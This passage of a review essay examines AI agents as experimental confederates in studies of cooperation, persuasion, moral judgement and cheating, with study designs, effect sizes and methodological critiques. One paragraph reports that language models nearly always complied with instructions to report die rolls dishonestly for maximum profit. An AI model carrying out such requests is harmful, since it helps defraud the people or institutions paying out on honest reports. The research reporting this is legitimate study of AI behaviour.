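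The personality was less well controlled. The agreeable robot gave a thumbs-up and smiled after a correct guess, while the rude one covered its face with its hand and looked angry after a wrong one. Any difference in liking could have come from the gestures, the faces or the words. Participants rated the agreeable robot 2.0 points higher on agreeableness, but also 1.9 points higher on emotional stability. In an earlier online test, 66 people who only read a sample conversation noticed a similar difference in emotional stability, so at least some of that difference came from the words.

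Becker, Ahrens and colleagues suggest that agreeableness may still improve performance, because participants who rated their robot as more agreeable tended to score higher. The reverse seems at least as likely, since people whose drawings the robot kept recognising probably came to think better of it. The randomised comparison, which avoids this problem, showed no clear effect.

### Changing an agent's face but not its moves

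The experiments that most cleanly separate the effect of an agent's manner from that of its moves predate language models. In a 2010 experiment by de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch, people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against two computer characters with animated faces. Both played tit for tat, but one had the facial expressions of a cooperative player and the other those of a selfish one. People cooperated significantly more with the cooperative-looking character, so the kind of emotion mattered, not just whether the character showed any.

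*Bayesian Model of the Social Effects of Emotion in Decision making* gives smiling after both players cooperate as an example of a cooperative expression. Competitive characters in this line of research smiled after exploiting the participant. A character that plays tit for tat can exploit someone only when that person cooperates immediately after defecting, so its smile would appear just as the person was trying to make peace and would presumably look like gloating. Both characters smiled, so the effect didn't arise simply because one was more cheerful.

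Even here, the two characters wouldn't have made the same moves in every game. If a smile persuaded someone to cooperate in round 3, the character would cooperate in round 4, giving that person another reason to continue. The result therefore includes these knock-on effects. But the expressions started them, because both characters followed the same rule and responded the same way to any given series of choices. The researchers could therefore attribute the difference to the expressions in a way that nobody can with the five GPT-4o agents.

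The expressions seem to have worked by helping people infer what their partner intended. Three further experiments in *Reverse Appraisal*, by de Melo, Gratch and Carnevale, studied how people use emotional displays to judge whether a partner is a cooperator or a competitor. Later work used longer games and real stakes. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, people played 20 rounds anonymously, and their points became tickets for a $30 lottery.

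The effect of an expression also depends on how the agent plays. De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, combined different expressions with two kinds of decision rule. Generous rules forgive some defections, while extortionate rules ensure that the agent does better than its partner. When the agent was generous, expressions increased or reduced cooperation depending on the intention they conveyed. When it was extortionate, they had no effect on participants' behaviour. People apparently stop paying attention to a partner's expressions once it is clearly taking advantage of them.

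### Single traits and bundles

The studies differ mainly in how much they allowed to change along with the trait:

| What the researchers varied | Agent | What they kept the same | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facial expressions** | Animated character playing tit for tat | Decision rule | Later moves, in response to participants |
| **Agreeableness of a robot** | Vicuna | Ability to recognise drawings | Gestures, faces, apparent emotional stability |
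| **Warmth and competence** | Gemini 2.0 | Level of the other trait in the prompt | Ratings of the other trait |
| **Five traits, each high or low** | GPT-4o | Average level of the other four traits in the prompt | The agent's own work on the advertisements |
| **Selfish, cooperative or fair persona** | GPT-4 | Message limit and reasoning steps | Moves, agreements, broken promises |
| **One of five traits set very high** | GPT-4o | Game and basic instructions | Moves, conversation, which trait was high |

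Only the experiments with facial expressions come close to isolating one feature of the partner, but that feature was an expression rather than a personality trait, and the characters couldn't hold a conversation. Kadambi and colleagues varied warmth and competence separately in the prompt, so their design can show which instruction matters more, but participants didn't perceive the two traits separately. Ju and Aral's random assignment allows the same comparison for five traits. In both studies, the measured effect reflects everything the instruction changed about the partner, not just the intended trait.

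The two studies in which language models played the game varied several traits and behaviours at once. This design works for questions about whole agents, such as which of three agents a company's customers will cooperate with, and Wang and colleagues answer that kind of question well. Their study doesn't show that people responded to fairness itself, because the fair agents also made more agreements than the other agents and broke promises at a different rate.

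The earlier design, which crosses warm and cold messages with two decision rules, is in effect the 2010 experiment with messages in place of faces. De Melo and Terada's result is a reason to add an exploitative rule. If friendly messages work like friendly faces, they may increase cooperation with a forgiving partner but not with an exploitative one.

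## What experiments on moral judgement and social influence have found

Games such as the prisoner's dilemma show how people treat a partner. Studies of how a partner changes people's opinions, including their views of right and wrong, depend much more on conversation. Flamino, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the limits of large language models in debating humans*, examined whether language models were ready to be confederates in such studies. Groups of six players debated which of four diets (vegan, vegetarian, pescatarian or omnivorous) best combined good nutrition with concern for the climate.

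For an hour, players paired off for private text conversations, and after each one they could switch their opinion to a different diet. Changing someone else's mind earned a player one point, and holding the most popular opinion at the end earned three. The researchers ran ten games with only people, ten with only agents, and 17 with three seats for people and three for agents. The 97 students who took part weren't told until the end whether any of the players were AI.

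The agents were less persuasive than people. Participants changed their minds 32 out of 250 times (13%) after talking to another person in an all-human game, but only 4 out of 134 times (3%) after talking to an agent. When participants in the mixed games named the most convincing player, they chose people 24 times and agents 18 times, even though a full game gave each participant three agents and only two other people to choose from. They named agents as the least convincing player 31 times and people 11 times.

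But the agents changed their own minds after 43 of the same 134 conversations, which may partly explain why people rarely did. A player who wants to be in the majority doesn't need to switch if the other player is about to. The agents' instructions were either to persuade the other player or to make sure they were in a majority, which encouraged them to give in. Conversations between a person and an agent led to more changes of mind than conversations between two people (47 in 134, compared with 32 in about 125), but nearly all of them were by the agents.

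A confederate that abandons its position in a third of its conversations isn't playing a fixed role, though a researcher could have a program hold the agent's opinion constant, much as a decision rule fixes its moves. Each agent also had a different mix of stubbornness, confidence, writing style and favourite diet. The researchers ruled out implausible mixes, such as a stubborn agent with very little confidence. Stubborn agents were therefore probably also more confident, and the study can't isolate the effect of either trait.

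About 27% of the people in the mixed games accused a player of being an AI, sometimes because an agent had replied to itself or greeted them again mid-conversation. Flamino and colleagues concluded that their agents weren't yet good enough to be confederates. The agents ran on GPT-4 and Llama 2, both from 2023, so this conclusion may not hold for current models.

### Adviser, target, and accomplice or witness

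An AI agent can play several roles in a study of morality, and what a trait setting controls depends on the role. When the agent is an adviser, it gives a moral opinion and the participant judges a case. The trait setting then controls which principle the agent's opinions follow, or how confidently it states them.

When the agent is a target, it acts well or badly, and the participant judges, punishes or helps it. The trait is an aspect of the agent's conduct, such as how selfishly it divides money. An accomplice agent encourages the participant to do wrong, and the trait might be how dishonest its suggestions are. A witness agent watches the participant do wrong, and the trait might be how closely it seems to be paying attention.

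Of the 12 studies discussed here, including the diet debate, only one varies a single trait of an AI agent by random assignment. Two vary only a piece of advice and its source or label, and another two vary whether a person or a machine receives or checks participants' reports. The other seven change something else, such as the number of agents or how participants give instructions.

### Moral advice

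*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the only single-trait study, gave GPT-4o one of two moral outlooks. The deontological agent based its arguments on rules that people shouldn't break even for a good result, while the utilitarian agent argued for whatever would produce the most well-being overall.

In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the agents, in about 2.5 exchanges each, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

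In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the act does too little good to justify the harm, so both principles reject it. Let c be the share of harmful acts that someone rejects when the principles agree, and i the share they reject when the principles conflict. The standard method then calculates a utilitarian score U and a deontological score D:

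U = c − i

D = i / (1 − U)

Suppose Ana rejects nine of the ten acts that both principles condemn and five of the ten on which they conflict. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and her deontological score is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83. Someone can score high on both with this method, whereas counting rejections would treat the two outlooks as opposites.

Each agent moved people towards its own principle. Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the deontological agent scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on D and 0.98 lower on U than people who had talked to the utilitarian agent. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 on D and 0.73 on U.

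Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the agents' arguments, but a simpler explanation is that people copied the agents' verdicts. Someone who copied every verdict of a strictly utilitarian agent would have c = 1 and i = 0, which gives the highest possible U. Copying a strictly deontological agent would give c = 1 and i = 1, and so the highest possible D. People could therefore get these scores without adopting any principle. New dilemmas would have been a better test two weeks later, because people judged the same 20 again and some may have remembered their earlier answers.

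In the second experiment, 274 Americans answered new questions after the dilemmas, rating 11 proposed policies that included mandatory vaccination, abortion rights and restrictions on gun ownership. The analysis suggests that the deontological agent strengthened people's deontological inclinations, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The policies don't all come from one political side, so people may have become warier of change in general. The utilitarian agent had no such effect. But Lyu and colleagues randomised the agents and not people's inclinations, so this analysis has the same weakness as the earlier attempts to adjust for an agent's moves.

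A single counterargument can also change moral judgements. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed their verdict on a trolley problem after receiving a counterargument from a language model. These problems involve deciding whether to kill one person to save several, either by diverting a runaway trolley or by pushing someone off a footbridge. The reversal rate didn't differ significantly between the two versions. Nobody received the same arguments from a person, so the study can't show whether the AI source mattered.

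### Groups of agents

Asch's confederates influenced people without giving any reasons. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the number of AI agents matters apart from their arguments. In the experiment, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which they knew were AI. The main arguments were scripted and identical in every condition. A single agent presented all of them, while several agents took turns.

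When the agents disagreed with participants, a group of three moved participants' opinions 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale. People who met a single agent moved 0.16 points the other way. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, much as Asch found with people. But when the agents agreed with participants, five agents made participants' opinions more extreme than three did.

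These results are imprecise because each condition had only about 30 people. The number of agents significantly affected opinions about video games but not about self-driving cars. The people who met five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others. Younger participants in this study were easier to influence, so the age difference should have made five agents look more persuasive, and it probably doesn't explain why five did no better than three.

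Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, used three GPT-4o agents in every condition and varied how many disagreed with the participant. In one condition, all three disagreed throughout. In another, one disagreed and two were supportive. In a third, one disagreed at first, and the two supporters then switched sides one after the other. The 127 participants discussed one factual question and one question of values, and reported their opinion and confidence after each of four rounds.

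On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents disagreed with them. On questions of values, the changes were smaller and less consistent. People eventually became more confident about factual questions when they watched the supporters change sides than when a single agent kept dissenting, perhaps because growing agreement felt like growing evidence. Three opposing agents presumably also made more arguments than one did, so their effect may not come from their number alone.

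Some participants dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men". Others thought repetitive agents were working together to pressure them, and held on to their opinions more firmly. Giving several agents almost the same prompt may therefore make a majority less convincing.

Experiments with robots have also had mixed results. According to *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one robot version of Asch's study found no significant conformity, while another found that people did conform. In a third, children went along with the robots but adults tended to resist.

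Value judgements hardly changed in Lee and Lee's study, while Lyu and colleagues changed moral judgements a lot. This may be because people often have settled views on public policy, whereas few have thought about the unusual dilemmas Lyu and colleagues used. Their participants also heard the same principle applied 20 times.

### Cheating with an AI, or in front of one

Many experiments on dishonesty use a die. Participants roll it in private and report the number, and higher numbers earn more money. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but a large group of honest people should report an average of about 3.5.

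Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, gave 1,817 people this task. Most of them first read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty, written by a person or by GPT-J, an open language model. These were the average reports when participants didn't know who had written the advice:

| | AI-generated advice | Human-written advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Encouraged dishonesty** | 4.59 | 4.58 |
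| **Encouraged honesty** | 4.00 | 3.92 |

People who read no advice reported 3.98, so dishonest advice increased cheating and honest advice had no effect. Disclosing who wrote the advice made no significant difference either.

The design avoids two problems discussed earlier. The researchers truthfully told participants who didn't know a text's source that it was equally likely to be a person or an AI. They also used 20 texts of each kind, so the result doesn't depend on one wording. But a short text can't respond to the reader, and the researchers had screened out incoherent or unclear ones. An earlier experiment, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021), used a similar design with GPT-2 and 1,572 participants, who played in pairs.

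People seem to cheat more when they report to a machine instead of a person. *Honesty in the digital age*, by Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, reports two experiments with 848 people. Participants flipped a coin ten times and earned money according to the results they reported. According to the University of Michigan School of Information, the cheating rate was 9% among those who reported to a person by video call or chat and 22% among those who reported to a bot. A fair coin produces nine or ten successes only about 1% of the time, and participants claimed this more than three times as often when they reported to the machine.

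This difference may disappear when the machine can catch cheats. In Protte and Mir Djawadi's *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), either a person or a machine checked die-roll reports, and participants lost money if the check exposed a lie. When participants knew how the checking worked, they cheated by similar amounts whether a person or a machine did it. When they didn't, they cheated by more with the machine, and tended either to be completely honest or to claim the maximum.

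A machine label can therefore change both how ashamed people would be to lie and how likely they think they are to get caught. A study of an AI witness needs to tell participants the chance of detection, or it may measure their guesses about technology. Protte and Mir Djawadi also cite experiments in which people cheated less in front of a robot or digital character that seemed aware of the situation than when they were alone, even if it couldn't intervene. Apparent awareness would be a good trait to vary on its own in an AI witness.

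People can also have an AI cheat for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people either report ten die rolls themselves or instruct a machine to report for them. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest, compared with about 75% when they had to write an explicit rule for the machine and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

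The last figure probably exaggerates the change. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would count as honest 14% of the time. In a later experiment, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and an AI, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from the AI than from the person.

When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned money by complying. The language models nearly always complied, although models may play fictional villains badly. A researcher who wants an AI accomplice to resemble a human one may have to tell it to object sometimes.

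### A victim who isn't real

The best-known experiments on wrongdoing used a human confederate as the victim. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram told participants they were helping to study how punishment affects learning. They had to give a "learner", supposedly another volunteer, a stronger electric shock after each wrong answer. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake, but in one version 65% of the 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts despite the learner's screams. Almost all participants showed signs of distress, and ethical objections later made it impossible to repeat such experiments in their original form.

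In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the learner with a computer-generated woman. All 34 participants knew that neither she nor the shocks were real. For 23 of them, she appeared life-sized behind a window, protested more and more, and finally slumped forward in silence. The other 11 met her briefly, then saw only her answers as text, with no protests.

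Many people reacted as though she were real. Six of the 23 who could see and hear her stopped before the last of the 20 shocks, while none of the 11 in the text group did. When she stopped answering near the end, people who could see her waited a median of 23 seconds before declaring her answer wrong, compared with 7 seconds in the text group. Some read the question out again, and two later admitted that they had emphasised the correct answers to help her. Their heart rates and sweating also indicated stress.

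The difference in early stopping is weaker evidence than it looks. If the six people who stopped had been split between the two groups by chance, all six would have been in the larger group about 7.5% of the time. However, the researchers excluded someone from that group who had stopped after only five shocks, so the results understate early stopping. The two groups also differed in whether the learner was visible, whether she was audible and whether she protested, so the study can't show which of these mattered.

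Because the learner was virtual, Slater and colleagues could study an extreme situation without deceiving anyone. Participants gave informed consent, were repeatedly told that they could stop, and at the end saw the learner say that she was fine. Virtual characters also let researchers study other scenes that would be unethical to stage with people. In *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*, Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020) placed 40 men in a virtual group that was harassing a woman in a bar. Half of the men also experienced the scene as the woman, and that half later conformed less in a virtual Milgram scenario.

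But participants' knowledge that the victim isn't real limits what their behaviour can show. If they stop early or become stressed, the scene has clearly affected them anyway, but if they carry on, they may be either obeying the experimenter or remembering that nobody is getting hurt. One participant said she had to keep reminding herself of this. So the 17 of 23 who gave every shock can't be compared with Milgram's 65%, even though the proportions are similar.

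Slater and colleagues suggest that participants knew the learner felt no pain but responded to an implicit sense that she did. The same reasoning applies to an AI confederate that participants know is software. A researcher can learn something about people's moral reactions if they apologise to it or refuse to harm it, but treating it badly may only show that they believe it has no feelings.

### Responsibility, guilt and harm

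Replacing a person with an AI in a study of morality also changes what participants are judging. They can blame a person who keeps all the money, but when software does the same, they may blame the company that made it, or nobody. They may also see no point in punishing something that can't suffer, or feel no guilt about cheating it.

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined the results of 146 studies that compared human and artificial partners with matched performance. The differences below are in standard deviations, and a negative number means that people showed less of the response towards machines:

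| Response | Difference | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping or sharing** | −0.65 | 9 |
| **Moral engagement, such as moral acts or guilt** | −0.38 | 8 |
| **Holding the partner responsible** | −0.51 | 12 |
| **Trust shown in behaviour** | −0.02 (not significant) | 18 |

Replacing a person with an openly labelled AI therefore seems riskier in studies of morality than in studies of trust.

The evidence on responsibility is less clear than the table suggests. In nine of the 12 studies, people imagined the interaction, and the difference was −0.63. In the three with real interactions, it was −0.19 and not significant, although three studies are too few to rule out a large effect. Leib and colleagues also asked people to divide responsibility for their die-roll report between themselves and their adviser. On a scale where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible, people who knew whether their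 adviser was an AI or a human gave AI advisers an average of 28 and human advisers 27. People may find it easier to share blame with a machine for their own choice than to blame it for a choice it made.

These doubts matter most when participants can punish or help the agent. None of the 12 studies gives an AI agent a good or bad character and then lets participants do either. Suppose a study did, and people paid $1.50 more to punish a selfish partner than a fair one when they thought the partner was a person, but only $0.50 more when they knew it was an AI. The smaller figure wouldn't show that people minded selfishness less, because some might have been just as annoyed but thought it absurd to fine a program. The researcher would need to ask participants whom they held responsible and whether they thought the punishment had hurt anyone.

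Telling participants that the AI is a person would give them a person to blame, but it could also bring back the ethical problem of Milgram's experiments. Slater and colleagues wrote that this problem would return if people could no longer tell virtual reality from reality. A language model that passes for human in a text conversation already meets that condition. It may be acceptable to let participants believe they have taken a few dollars from a stranger, but it isn't acceptable to make them believe they have seriously hurt someone.

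A researcher can make the harm real without lying by again having the AI play for a real person, this time one who agrees beforehand to lose whatever participants take away. But that person didn't choose the AI's moves, so some participants may refuse to punish a selfish AI because they think it would be unfair to the person it plays for.

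## Whether the results apply to dealings between people

A researcher can control an AI confederate well and still learn little about how people treat each other. That depends on the study's ecological validity, the extent to which behaviour in the study matches behaviour in the real situation of interest. A study can match the real situation in some respects and not in others. Suppose the real situation is two colleagues deciding whether to trust each other:

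| | Typical study with an AI confederate | Two colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Who the partner seems to be** | Software, or a "person" whom some participants doubt | A person |
| **Channel** | Typed messages | Voice, face and text |
| **Stakes** | A few dollars | Pay, reputation, friendship |
| **Length of the relationship** | Minutes | Months or years |
| **Partner's behaviour** | Whatever the model produces | Something a person would do |

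Some of these gaps also exist in experiments without AI. Two students who type messages to each other for ten minutes also have little at stake and no shared history. Comparing AI partners with human partners in the same laboratory therefore tests only whether the partner's apparent nature and behaviour matter. Most of the evidence comes from such comparisons.

### How large the machine penalty is

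*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls the machine penalty a recurrent finding and cites research in which people were more willing to exploit machines and felt less guilty about it. But the size of the penalty varies a lot. In Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, the average difference was 0.65 standard deviations for helping and sharing, but only 0.09 across 13 studies of strategic choices in economic games, where it wasn't statistically significant.

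An experiment in two countries suggests one reason for the variation. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) had 600 people in Japan play a single round of a game with either a person or an AI, and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Everyone knew which kind of partner they had. The AI cooperated with the same probability as people in the same role.

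Some participants played a simple trust game. The first player could end the game, which gave both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player could then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Others played a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how many people cooperated:

| Decision | US, human partner | US, AI partner | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner |
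|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusting the partner (first player)** | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| **Repaying trust (second player)** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Americans trusted the AI about as readily as they trusted a person, but when the AI cooperated first, two thirds of them exploited it. They already knew that it had cooperated, so fear of losing money can't explain this. Americans who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 for Japanese participants who did the same.

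In Japan, Karpus and colleagues found no significant penalty, and the penalty for second players was significantly smaller than in the United States. This doesn't show that Japanese people treat machines and people alike, because second players in Japan still repaid the AI less often than they repaid a person. The gap was 10 percentage points, and the confidence interval is wide enough to allow a penalty of more than 20. Both sets of data also predate ChatGPT, and attitudes to machines may have changed since then.

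These participants knew what their partner was, so the results combine the effect of the label with any beliefs people had about how an AI would play. *When Trust Collides*, the 30-participant study mentioned earlier, changed only the label. An experimenter sat in the other room as the supposed human opponent, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the moves in all three games. Over 50 rounds with each opponent, participants cooperated 54.0% of the time with the "human", 47.7% with the "language model" and 47.5% with the "rule-based AI". They also took about 14% longer to decide with the "human" than with the "language model".

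Labelling the partner an AI therefore lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points, but the effect differed between men and women. Men cooperated with the "human" 58% of the time, with the "language model" 51% and with the "rule-based AI" 42%. Women cooperated more with the "rule-based AI" than with the "language model". The study had only 15 men and 15 women, so this pattern may not replicate. Every participant also saw all three labels and could easily guess what the researchers were comparing.

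The penalty also depends on what people can see and do. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against supposed machines. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that when feedback was anonymous and covered the whole group, the group's behaviour, not the partners' labels, predicted cooperation. This makes sense, since people can't easily single out a machine when they see only what the group did.

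### Whether conversation removes the penalty

In the games that Karpus and colleagues used, players couldn't talk. The repeated prisoner's dilemma in *Playing Against the Machine* allowed conversation and included pairs of people as a benchmark. Each of the 234 participants played seven games, and after every round a game had an 80% chance of continuing. Participants knew whether they were playing GPT-5.2 or another person:

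| Partner and chat | Participants | How often participants cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **AI, no chat** | 54 | 49% |
| **AI, chat before the first round** | 72 | 84% |
| **AI, chat before every round** | 54 | 85% |
| **Person, chat before every round** | 54 | 76% |

There was no machine penalty when people could talk to their partner. They cooperated 8 points more with the AI than with a person, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The comparison is imperfect because the human pairs played at a different university and had 40 seconds for each chat instead of 120. There were also no human pairs without chat, so the study can't show whether conversation removed a penalty or whether there was none to begin with.

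Even without a penalty, repeated chatting affected cooperation with the AI differently from cooperation between people. Chatting before every round, instead of only at the start, raised cooperation with the AI by less than one point, but in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs it raised cooperation between people by 11 points. A researcher using an AI confederate would therefore have wrongly concluded that continued chatting barely affects cooperation between people.

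*Playing Against the Machine* suggests that further conversation had no breakdown in cooperation to repair, because the AI opened with cooperation in at least 89% of games and rarely defected first. In the earlier experiment, each move also had a 10% chance of being reversed, which probably gave people more misunderstandings to talk through. Either way, the benefit of talking depended on how often things went wrong.

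### Partners who don't behave like people

GPT-5.2 also differed from human partners in how it punished and how it talked. Without chat, it retaliated almost every time a participant defected, for 2.4 rounds on average, and often continued until the end of the game. People retaliated less often and for shorter periods. When chat was available before every round, the AI threatened to punish defection in about 64% of its messages. People who played each other never did so, and half of their messages were no more than two words long.

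Participants seem to have adapted to playing an AI. Judging by the strategies that best fit their play, about 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% of those who played a person. Tit for tat was the most common strategy with a person. These estimates are rough, because the strategies look the same until somebody defects, and in the AI games with chat only about one round in six came after a defection.

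The developers of the alter_ego software, in their prisoner's dilemma between students and GPT-4, also found a mismatch between what people expected and what the model did. In August 2023, 304 students each played ten rounds in which GPT-4 moved first. GPT-4 usually began by cooperating, but between 32% and 44% of students defected in the first round, depending on how the researchers described the game. GPT-4 then retaliated. With a neutral description, students who defected in the first round earned 102 points on average over the whole game, and those who cooperated earned 169. (The defectors may have played differently in later rounds too, so the first move needn't account for the whole gap.)

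The description of the game affected cooperation differently when a student played GPT-4 than when two people or two copies of GPT-4 played each other. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated less if the researchers called the game a competition or told them they had a joint enemy. In an earlier experiment, pairs of people also cooperated less in a competition, and perhaps slightly less with a joint enemy. But when a student played GPT-4, cooperation was highest with a joint enemy, mainly because of GPT-4's choices.

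A researcher who wants to learn about people can reduce this problem by first recording how pairs of people behave, then keeping the agent within that range. Karpus and colleagues did this for a single move by copying the human rate of cooperation. In a longer game, the agent could be set to retaliate about as often and for as long as people do, and to write messages no longer than theirs. Such an agent is less useful for studying extreme traits, but people rarely meet those in each other.

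### When the penalty changes the effect of a trait

As with the AI label in the earlier trust-game example, a machine penalty distorts the measured effect of a trait only if the penalty depends on the trait:

effect with AI partners = effect with people − (penalty for generous AI − penalty for selfish AI)

Here are invented cooperation rates for both cases:

| | Human partner | AI partner, constant penalty | AI partner, varying penalty |
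|---|---|---|---|
| **Generous partner** | 70% | 55% | 45% |
| **Selfish partner** | 30% | 15% | 25% |
| **Effect of generosity** | 40 points | 40 points | 20 points |

With the constant penalty, people cooperate 15 points less with both the generous AI and the selfish one. With the varying penalty, they cooperate 25 points less with the generous AI and 5 points less with the selfish one, which halves the effect of generosity. Both penalties average 15 points, so a researcher who measures only the average drop in cooperation with AIs can't tell the two penalties apart.

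The penalty quite likely varies with how generous the partner is. People can exploit a partner only if it cooperates, and most would defect against a selfish partner whether it was a person or a machine. The largest penalty in Karpus and colleagues' data, 41 points, was among Americans who knew that the AI had just trusted them. A study with an openly labelled AI may therefore underestimate how much people repay each other's generosity. Studies of whether people trust a generous partner in the first place may be safer, since American first players showed no penalty. That is only a guess, because the penalty could average zero and still differ between generous and selfish partners.

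For other traits, the experiment could instead overstate the effect. If a warm manner makes an AI seem more like a person, it may reduce the penalty. With a penalty of 5 points for a warm AI and 25 for a cold one, a true effect of 40 points would look like 60.

Whether a penalty counts as constant also depends on whether the researcher measures it in percentage points or as a proportion. Suppose people cooperate 40% less often with any AI than with a comparable person. The rates in the table would fall from 70% to 42% and from 30% to 18%. The effect of generosity would then fall from 40 points to 24, even though the proportional penalty is the same for both partners. Researchers who plan to apply a result to people should say beforehand which of the two measures they assume is constant.

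Some indirect evidence suggests that trait effects can persist in an artificial setting. Bombari and colleagues describe a study in which participants played patients and met a virtual doctor who was either dominant or not. They behaved differently with the two doctors, regardless of how real the encounter felt to them. But people can feel present in a virtual surgery without believing that the doctor is a person.

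### Repeating the trait contrast with human confederates

The direct test would have some participants meet a generous or selfish AI and others meet a trained human confederate playing the same part. If generosity had the same effect in both groups, the penalty would be constant for that trait and task. None of the game experiments described so far made this comparison. Wang and colleagues compared their fair agents with ordinary students, not with people trained to play fair, selfish and cooperative characters.

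The AI and the actors have to show the trait equally strongly. If raters give the warm AI a 6 for warmth and the warm actor a 5, the two halves of the experiment may give different results even if people respond to warmth from each in the same way. The actors also need the same decision rule, word limit and chat window as the AI, or the comparison will mix the effects of those differences with the effect of using an AI instead of an actor.

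If the trait effects differ, the researcher can add a group that interacts with the same AI but is told it is a person. This separates the effect of what participants are told from the effect of how the AI behaves, as in the earlier table of actual and stated partners.

This test needs a lot of people. Suppose each participant makes one choice, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are 100 participants in each of the four groups. The standard error of the difference between the two trait effects is

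√(4 × 0.5² / 100) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. The 20-point difference in the table would be only two standard errors, so the study would miss it about half the time.

Showing that the penalty is constant is even harder. The earlier formula for showing that two trait settings are equivalent, n = 17(s/m)², becomes n = 34(s/m)² when the researcher compares two differences. To show that the penalties differ by less than 10 points, each group would need

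n = 34 × (0.5 / 0.1)² = 850

participants. The human confederates would have to perform 1,700 times. Taking each participant's average over several rounds would help, because averages vary less than single choices. If it reduced the standard deviation to 0.3, each group would need about 306 people. The researcher would also have to hire many confederates, for the statistical reasons given earlier.

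Few laboratories can afford this for every study. A more realistic plan would be for several laboratories to test a common trait once, in a standard game, and then use AI confederates for follow-up studies of that trait in similar games. The comparison would be valid only for the kind of participants they tested, since an effect that carries over in Japan may not carry over in the United States.

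### Separating the words from the body

An AI is a better substitute for someone who is texting than for someone in the room, because text hides many of the differences between people and machines. Zhou and colleagues found that people rated machines 0.71 standard deviations less competent than humans when they met them face to face, but only 0.28 less when they interacted through a computer. Machines were also rated less likeable than humans when the two looked different, but the gap was not significant when they looked the same.

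Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie of the London School of Economics gave chatbots a human body by using an "echoborg", a person who wears a hidden earpiece and repeats aloud whatever a chatbot writes. Milgram, who ran the electric shock experiments, had used the same technique in the late 1970s to let one person speak through another. In one test, he supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and the teachers didn't notice.

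*A truly human interface* (Corti and Gillespie, 2015) reports three experiments with chatbots of the time. In one, 41 people expected a ten-minute conversation with another participant. They spoke aloud, and a researcher in the next room typed their words into a chatbot. About half read the replies on a screen, and the rest heard them from a young woman sitting opposite them.

Meeting the woman in person mostly changed how people explained the strange replies. Of the 21 people who read the replies on a screen, 14 later said they had felt they were talking to a machine, compared with only 3 of the 20 who met her. Fifteen of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script. The people who met her were also less comfortable than those who read the replies (3.4 out of 10, compared with 5.5), and they rated her no more human-like than the other group rated the text.

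In another experiment, Corti and Gillespie told 58 people that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to be a chatbot. Of the 28 who met the partner in person, 22 thought the partner was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read the replies. The words came from the same chatbot in both groups, so the partner's body alone was enough to make most people think the words were a human's.

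Their third experiment, a Turing test, suggests that the body matters less when the words are more humanlike. Having a person speak the chatbot's replies raised its rating for seeming human from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 10. Having someone speak a real human's replies made no significant difference to ratings, which stayed above 8. Current language models write much more like people than these chatbots did, so giving them a body might add little to how human they seem, though it could still affect how comfortable or obliged people feel.

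A later study also varied what people knew. Corti and Gillespie (2016), in *Co-constructing intersubjectivity with artificial conversational agents*, combined the two channels with two sets of instructions. Some people knew that a chatbot was producing the words, and others assumed they were talking to an ordinary person. The researchers then looked at how often people tried to clear up misunderstandings. People did this less when the replies appeared on a screen, and also less when they knew about the chatbot. (LSE's *Altercations with A.I. or correcting a chat bot*, a summary for the public, describes the body as making no difference, but the paper reports that it did.)

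People often repair trust by sorting out a misunderstanding. If an AI confederate says something that sounds selfish, a participant who knows it is software may let the remark pass, but might ask a person to explain it. The two conversations would then go differently even if the AI and the person had started with the same words.

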